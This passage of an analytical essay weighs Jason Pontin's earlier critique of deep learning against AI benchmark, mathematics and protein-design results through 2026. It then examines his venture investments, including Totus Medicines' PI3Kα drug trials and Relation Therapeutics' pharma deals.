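LeCun had already replied to Marcus and Pontin on Twitter, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, and said the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had made was "exactly zero". Thomas Dietterich, a former head of the main AI association, objected that neural networks learn how to represent a sentence as well as how to map inputs to outputs, and that they already translated better than any system built from hand-written rules.

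LeCun was rude, but he had found the weak point in Pontin's case. Labelled examples are expensive because somebody has to write the labels, as Pontin knew from his 12 cents. But a network can also learn by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which already contains the right answer. Large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, get most of their training that way.

In a 2020 interview quoted in *Deep Learning will do Everything?* (2020), Hinton said that deep learning would be able to do everything, but that it would need "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" and a massive increase in scale. He was sometimes wrong about timing. In 2016 he advised people to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, as Marcus recalled in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), but radiologists were still at work in 2022.

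### Language and unfamiliar games

The claim about language failed first. In the 2019 interview, Marcus said that no system could follow a conversation like the one the three of them were having, and that AI was no closer to doing so than it had been in 1959. OpenAI released ChatGPT three years later. Franzen reported in *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) that by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model could take an instruction in plain English and carry it out across websites, spreadsheets and desktop programs. Someone who agrees with Searle can still deny that the model understands the instruction, but Pontin was writing about what deep learning could do, and he was wrong about that.

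Abstract reasoning is harder to test. In 2019 Chollet introduced ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, to measure it. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers should not help. For several years the results supported what Chollet had told Pontin. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of hand-written rules.

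Chollet and his colleagues made the puzzles harder in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent in May 2025, and a forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, cited results like that as strong evidence against human-level AI arriving very soon. The third version, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Marcus had proposed much the same test in 2019, when he said that a person can work out something about a new game within minutes and that machines still couldn't.

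The November 2026 scores come from ARC Prize, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| Test | Earlier score | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 100% |

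The two setups differ in the software around the model, called a harness. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long sessions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for relying on the higher figure when it launched GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup. The criticism is fair, but 70.3 percent is still far above the score of under 1 percent eight months earlier.

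Training on similar puzzles may partly explain the results on the older ones. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the test's number code for colours, though the code wasn't in the prompt. The foundation concluded that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material, and pointed out that a company could generate and solve millions of similar puzzles. That explanation is less convincing for the games, because the designers required each one to differ from the others and from existing video games.

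ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* avoids calling the model a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most situations in the world. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported users' complaints alongside the perfect score. But Pontin claimed that deep learning would not lead to an AI that reasons abstractly and generalises, and working out an unknown game from scratch requires both.

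A result in mathematics supports the same conclusion. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

### What "by itself" still protects

Pontin's third claim, about ordinary activities, was more cautious because he limited it to deep learning "by itself". AI can now do a good deal of office work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the newer models mainly as tools for professional work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner described how Anthropic's Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

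A computer can check the proof and the translation, which isn't true of the results of most jobs. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, and a translated program has to behave like the original. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that AI can automate work where the model already knows the field and there is an exact test of success. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also expected the model to do best in such fields and to have many problems with open-ended tasks. So the evidence is much stronger for programming than for, say, managing a school.

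Current systems also add much to the kind of network Pontin described. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits both pretraining, the initial learning from a very large body of data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts. The finished model can reason at length before answering and can use other software. A defender of the column could call these the new methods the sceptics had asked for.

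The defence is weak for reinforcement learning, which still adjusts the weights of a neural network by backpropagation. The system that played Breakout already combined reinforcement learning with a neural network. Marcus treated that combination as deep learning in 2018, when it failed after someone moved the paddle, so it still counts as deep learning now that it succeeds.

The defence has a stronger argument when it points to other software. Lean, web browsers and the programs that run a model's code are ordinary software with rules that people wrote. Marcus had long wanted to combine neural networks with symbols and logical rules, and he felt vindicated when ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra kept track of the games in a compact notation of its own, with entries such as "retract10 to2". But the model made up that notation as it played, and it scored 99.9 percent without a place to run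 code, which ARC Prize gave it only in a separate test. OpenAI has published too little about the model's design to rule out some symbolic component, but the results don't require one.

Reasoning before answering is the development that best supports Pontin's side, and particularly Chollet. As of March 2026, language models that had only been pretrained and did no extra reasoning still did badly on the original ARC puzzles from 2019, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Making networks bigger was not enough, as Chollet had told Pontin. The qualifier "by itself" therefore protects only a quite narrow claim. Deep learning as engineers practised it in 2018 probably would not have automated much office work, however large the networks became. But the methods that made the difference were built on top of it within a few years, much sooner than a reader of the column would have expected.

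### Data, robots and explanations

The charge that deep learning is greedy is now half right. Training a leading model takes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but a trained model can learn something new from very little data. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no way to learn a concept from a spoken or written definition, such as that of "schmister", a word he invented for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. Any current chatbot can do this. In the adapted setup of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's efficiency because it leaves out the model's training, which was far more extensive than a person's practice at video games.

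None of these successes involved a robot. A proof, a translated program and a game on a grid all exist inside a computer, where an action has exactly the effect the rules specify and a mistake usually does little harm. At the end of his column, Pontin hoped for machines that would clean toilets as well as discover drugs. Robots have improved since Domingos complained about the bottle and the cup. In 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen in training, although it often made mistakes. Waymo was by then selling rides in driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars can request advice from remote staff in ambiguous situations, an arrangement much like the one Bezos described to Pontin in 2007. Pontin's caution looks much better justified for physical work than for language.

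Opacity has changed least. A chatbot will give reasons for an answer, but nobody can be sure that those reasons produced it. The same is true of people, who Brooks said "rationalize". On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, Marcus complained that scientists knew little about how it worked, which made him less confident about what it could do and what new risks it might bring. In the standard setup, ARC Prize's testers could read the notes that the model wrote for itself. The adapted setup, which raised the model's score from 62.7 percent to 99.9 percent, also preserves reasoning that the testers cannot see.

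## Investing in science companies at Flagship Pioneering and DCVC

Pontin moved from editing to venture investing in stages, because his first job in venture capital was still partly editorial. An editor who misjudges a start-up can correct the mistake in the next issue, but an investor may own part of the company for ten years, often with a seat on its board and little freedom to discuss its problems in public.

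Flagship Pioneering, which Noubar Afeyan founded in 2000, invents most of its companies instead of choosing among founders seeking money. Its scientists start with a speculative question, such as whether a patient's own cells could make a drug from genetic instructions, and look for reasons the idea would fail. If they don't find a fatal flaw, Flagship sets up a numbered prototype company and pays for the first experiments. Prototypes that do well get a proper name, a chief executive and eventually outside investment. Moderna, which made one of the main Covid-19 vaccines, began this way in 2010. The method gives Flagship a large share of each success and lets it drop weak ideas cheaply.

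Pontin was senior partner and chief editor at Flagship, according to the firm's profile of him. He advised the firm on its publishing and also advised its companies, including those working on therapeutics and agriculture, according to a speaker biography for SOSV's climate technology event. His 2019 conversation with Marcus and Brooks was one of several interviews he did for Flagship's site. Another was with the cancer biologist Cigall Kadoch, who had co-founded Foghorn Therapeutics with Flagship. Pontin's employer had therefore already decided that the company deserved its money, whereas at MIT he could have asked whether such a company did.

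### DCVC and its slow companies

Pontin joined DCVC as a partner in March 2021. DCVC later promoted him and three colleagues to general partner, in 2023 according to an online career profile. The firm's site still listed him in that role in January 2026.

Matt Ocko and Zachary Bogue started DCVC, originally called Data Collective, in 2011. It invests in companies built on new science or engineering, which investors call deep tech. Marinova (2019), in *Venture Firm Data Collective Raises $725 Million to Invest in ‘Deep Tech’*, reported that the money for DCVC's fifth main fund came from university endowments, charities, insurers and pension funds.

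DCVC invests heavily in biotechnology and energy, fields for which Pontin had called venture investors too impatient in his 2012 essay. Ocko told Marinova that deep tech companies take somewhat longer to grow, and that a bigger fund lets the firm keep supporting them. But he also said that DCVC was "most explicitly not a double bottom line fund", meaning that it doesn't count social good as part of its returns. With a larger fund, DCVC can wait longer for a profit, but it still won't pay for work on unprofitable problems, so this addresses only half of Pontin's complaint.

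DCVC (2026) describes its companies' technology as a "flywheel" of proprietary data, heavy computing and lessons from real-world use. A company trains a model on data that only it has collected, the model improves the product, and customers or experiments then produce more data. If this works, a competitor with an equally good model still can't catch up easily, because it lacks the data.

According to DCVC's biography of him, Pontin finds and funds young companies in computational biology and chemistry, and leads the staff who tell the public about the firm's investments. General partners commonly share about a fifth of a fund's profits. On those terms, a $725 million fund that doubled its investors' money would pay its partners $145 million. Pontin's magazine Red Herring profited from enthusiasm about start-ups through their advertising, but at DCVC he can profit from it directly. His praise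 of a company in the portfolio therefore deserves about as much trust as an advertisement.

The same goes for what he says as an investor about AI, because DCVC promotes many of its companies by highlighting their use of it. His Wired column and the 2019 interview predate this interest. They concern what deep learning could not do, so they are a poor guide to his views on regulation or catastrophic risk.

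### Totus Medicines

Pontin founded Totus with Neil Dhawan while still at Flagship. He was also its first investor, through a fund called Social Impact Capital, and a founding board member. Parsers VC, a database of investments, lists DCVC as an investor from February 2022, about a year after Pontin joined the firm. DCVC seems to have invested in a company in which its partner already had an interest. That is legal and fairly common in venture capital, but it makes DCVC's investment weak evidence of what an independent investor would have thought of Totus.

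Totus looks for small-molecule drugs, which are usually taken as pills. It specialises in covalent drugs, which bond permanently to a protein. Most drugs attach to a protein and come loose again, so the patient needs enough in the blood to replace them. A covalent drug stays attached until the cell makes a new copy of the protein, so a low dose can last. But it can also bond permanently to the wrong protein, so selectivity is especially important.

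The company searches for these molecules with a DNA-encoded library. A search of this type generally goes as follows:

1. Chemists build molecules from interchangeable parts and attach a short piece of DNA to each one as a label. With 700 choices for each of three parts, they get 343 million different molecules.
2. They mix the whole library with the target protein in one experiment.
3. They wash away everything that hasn't stuck. Covalent molecules can stand very thorough washing.
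4. A sequencing machine reads the DNA labels that remain, which identifies the molecules that bonded.
5. A machine-learning program looks for patterns in the results and predicts which other molecules should bond, including some that nobody has made.
6. Chemists make the most promising ones without the DNA and test them.

DCVC's *Totus Medicines* mentions tests in cells as well as large-scale machine learning. Computation is used mainly in the fifth step. This arrangement suits a sceptic of deep learning rather well, because the library supplies the huge amount of data that such programs need and laboratory tests will show if the program fails on an unfamiliar molecule. A good molecule also works even if nobody can explain why the program recommended it.

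The company has lowered its claims about the platform's scale. In December 2023 the funding-news site FinSMEs described the platform as screening billions of candidates against thousands of targets at once. Totus Medicines (2025) put it at "several hundred million" candidates against "multiple targets". Pontin's biography on DCVC's site still had the larger figures a year later, along with a claim that the platform finds drugs thousands of times faster than traditional methods.

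That claim can apply only to the search. Totus Medicines said in *TOS-358 is the first highly specific, potent inhibitor of PI3Kα* (2023) that it had taken 18 months to reach the point of asking the US regulator for permission to test its first drug in people. A competitor that needed six years would have taken four times as long.

Totus has raised $106 million, $40 million of it in 2021 and $66 million in 2023. S&P Global (2023) reported that DCVC led the second round.

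### What the trials have shown

The drug, TOS-358, blocks PI3Kα, an enzyme that helps trigger cell growth and that mutations make overactive in many breast cancers. The US regulator approved another drug that blocks this enzyme, alpelisib, in 2019, so TOS-358 can show that Totus makes a better drug against a known target. DCVC promotes Totus with the slogan "Making the entire human genome druggable". Totus's next programme, against a protein called IRF5 that has no drug yet, would be a better test of that slogan.

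The first patient took TOS-358 in April 2023. In *Initial results from the phase I, first-in-human study*, Fakih, Sohal and colleagues (2024) described 28 patients, 19 with bowel cancer. The drug occupied more than 90 percent of its target at every dose, which is good evidence that the covalent chemistry works in people. The researchers, some of them Totus employees, mentioned early signs of an effect on tumours but gave no response rate.

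Totus Medicines (2026) reported results from a drug trial in March. Tumours responded in 15 percent of patients in the group it used to judge the drug's effect, which in such trials normally means that they shrank by at least 30 percent. The company put more emphasis on its disease control rate of 75 percent, which also counts patients whose tumours stopped growing for a while. It did not give the size of the group, but all its overall percentages are multiples of five, which would fit 20 patients, three of whom responded. If so, the true response rate could easily be anywhere from 3 to 38 percent.

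The safety results are more impressive. PI3Kα also carries insulin's signal, so drugs that block it tend to raise blood sugar, but only two of 54 patients needed continuing insulin. Still, when Totus presented animal results in *TOS 358 a first in class covalent PI3Kα inhibitor* (2023), it promised in the full title that effective doses would not significantly raise blood sugar. Patients' blood sugar did rise, though mostly mildly, and the company now calls this an expected effect.

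In May 2026 Totus announced interim results for TOS-358 combined with fulvestrant, an established hormone drug for breast cancer. 1stOncology's *Totus Medicines Presents Early Phase 1b Clinical Data* (2026) gave the disease control rate as 100 percent. Totus also reported a clinical benefit rate of 89 percent, which eight patients out of nine would produce. This measure is stricter and usually requires about six months without the cancer getting worse. Fulvestrant can also hold tumours steady on its own, so only a comparison with patients taking it alone would show how much TOS-358 contributes.

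Fakih and colleagues had expected this combination trial to start in the second half of 2024, but it began in January 2026. About six years after its founding, Totus has one drug in the first of the three usual phases of testing. The drug may be good, but although Totus can search for molecules quickly, testing them is still slow. The eight to ten years that Pontin once gave as investors' limit will probably pass before pharmacies can sell the drug.

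### Relation Therapeutics and the rest of the portfolio

Relation Therapeutics, a London company, studies human tissue and genetic data to find which proteins a drug for a disease should act on, an earlier step in drug discovery than the one Totus works on. A profile in the Draftboard directory, an unofficial source, lists Pontin as a member of Relation's board.

In December 2025 Novartis hired Relation to look for targets in allergic diseases. The headline of Bloomberg's *Novartis Strikes Deal With UK Biotech for Up To $1.7 Billion* (2025) gives the largest possible payment. Relation (2025) announced $55 million in firm commitments, about 3 percent of the total, covering an initial payment, research funding and a purchase of Relation's shares. Mintz, the law firm that advised Relation, gives the same terms. The other $1.7 billion depends on drugs reaching milestones in the laboratory, in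 trials and on the market, and most drug programmes fail before reaching the market.

The Novartis deal is still better evidence than a funding round led by one's own firm, because Novartis has its own scientists to judge the work. Novartis was also Relation's second such customer, after GSK signed two agreements worth $45 million up front a year earlier, according to pharmaphorum's *Lab-in-a-loop specialist Relation attracts Novartis alliance*. These deals don't show that Relation's targets lead to working drugs.

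Draftboard also lists Pontin on the boards of Dayhoff Labs, Kanvas Biosciences, Recycleye and AquaFortus, and names the water-treatment company ZwitterCo among his investments. He was the first investor in Menten AI. AquaFortus, which recovers clean water and minerals from very salty industrial waste, appointed a new chief executive in early 2026. DCVC reported the appointment in a newsletter that covered many funding rounds and contracts but no closures or write-offs. Venture firms seldom publish what they paid for a stake or what they got for it, so nobody can work out Pontin's success rate from announcements like these.

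### General-purpose models as competitors

Pontin's companies have to show that their specialised methods are worth paying for when general-purpose AI models can do some of the same work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported that models not built for biology had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code.

In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to stick to five medically important targets. Specialised models then filled in the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and chose which candidates to test. Onava, a protein company, made 322 of them, and 35 stuck to their targets, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). More than half of the successes were for one target, and another target had only one, according to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6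 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

The table compares OpenAI's results with those of specialised models.

| Task | OpenAI's models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Small binding proteins, tested in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in an earlier study) |
| Building a protein around a fixed part, judged by computer | 43.7% (unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
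| Designing a protein with a given overall shape, judged by computer | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein, judged by computer | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The laboratory figures come from separate experiments with partly different targets, so they don't prove that RFdiffusion is better. OpenAI acknowledged that its models may have memorised some of the answers to the computer tests, and the models were still poor at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence.

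The last row is closest to Totus's business. A general model that beats a specialised one by that much could replace some of the software a small drug company writes. But it can't replace the experiment that tests hundreds of millions of molecules against a protein, and a model can learn little from public data about a target that no drug has ever hit. Relation's human tissue data give it similar protection. Both companies can also use the general models themselves. General models most threaten a company whose only product is a design program.

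Some buyers still pay for specialised models. In early 2026 GSK agreed to pay $50 million over five years for the cancer models of Noetik, another company in DCVC's portfolio. But GSK signed before OpenAI published its results, and general models have become much easier for outsiders to use. In August a team of stock-market researchers spent a day at Anthropic's offices and asked Claude to design proteins. More than 300 copies of the model worked overnight and sent their designs to a laboratory, according to *Citrini Therapeutics* (Citrini, 2026).

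The AI companies have also begun to develop drugs themselves. *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) lists Anthropic's purchases of Coefficient Bio, reportedly for $400 million in stock, and of a one-person company working on rare diseases. Ellis-Taitt thinks specialist AI firms have only a short time to show that they offer something the big labs can't build or buy. The AI labs are also a new group of rich buyers, and for Pontin as an investor, the sale of a company he had backed would not be a bad result.
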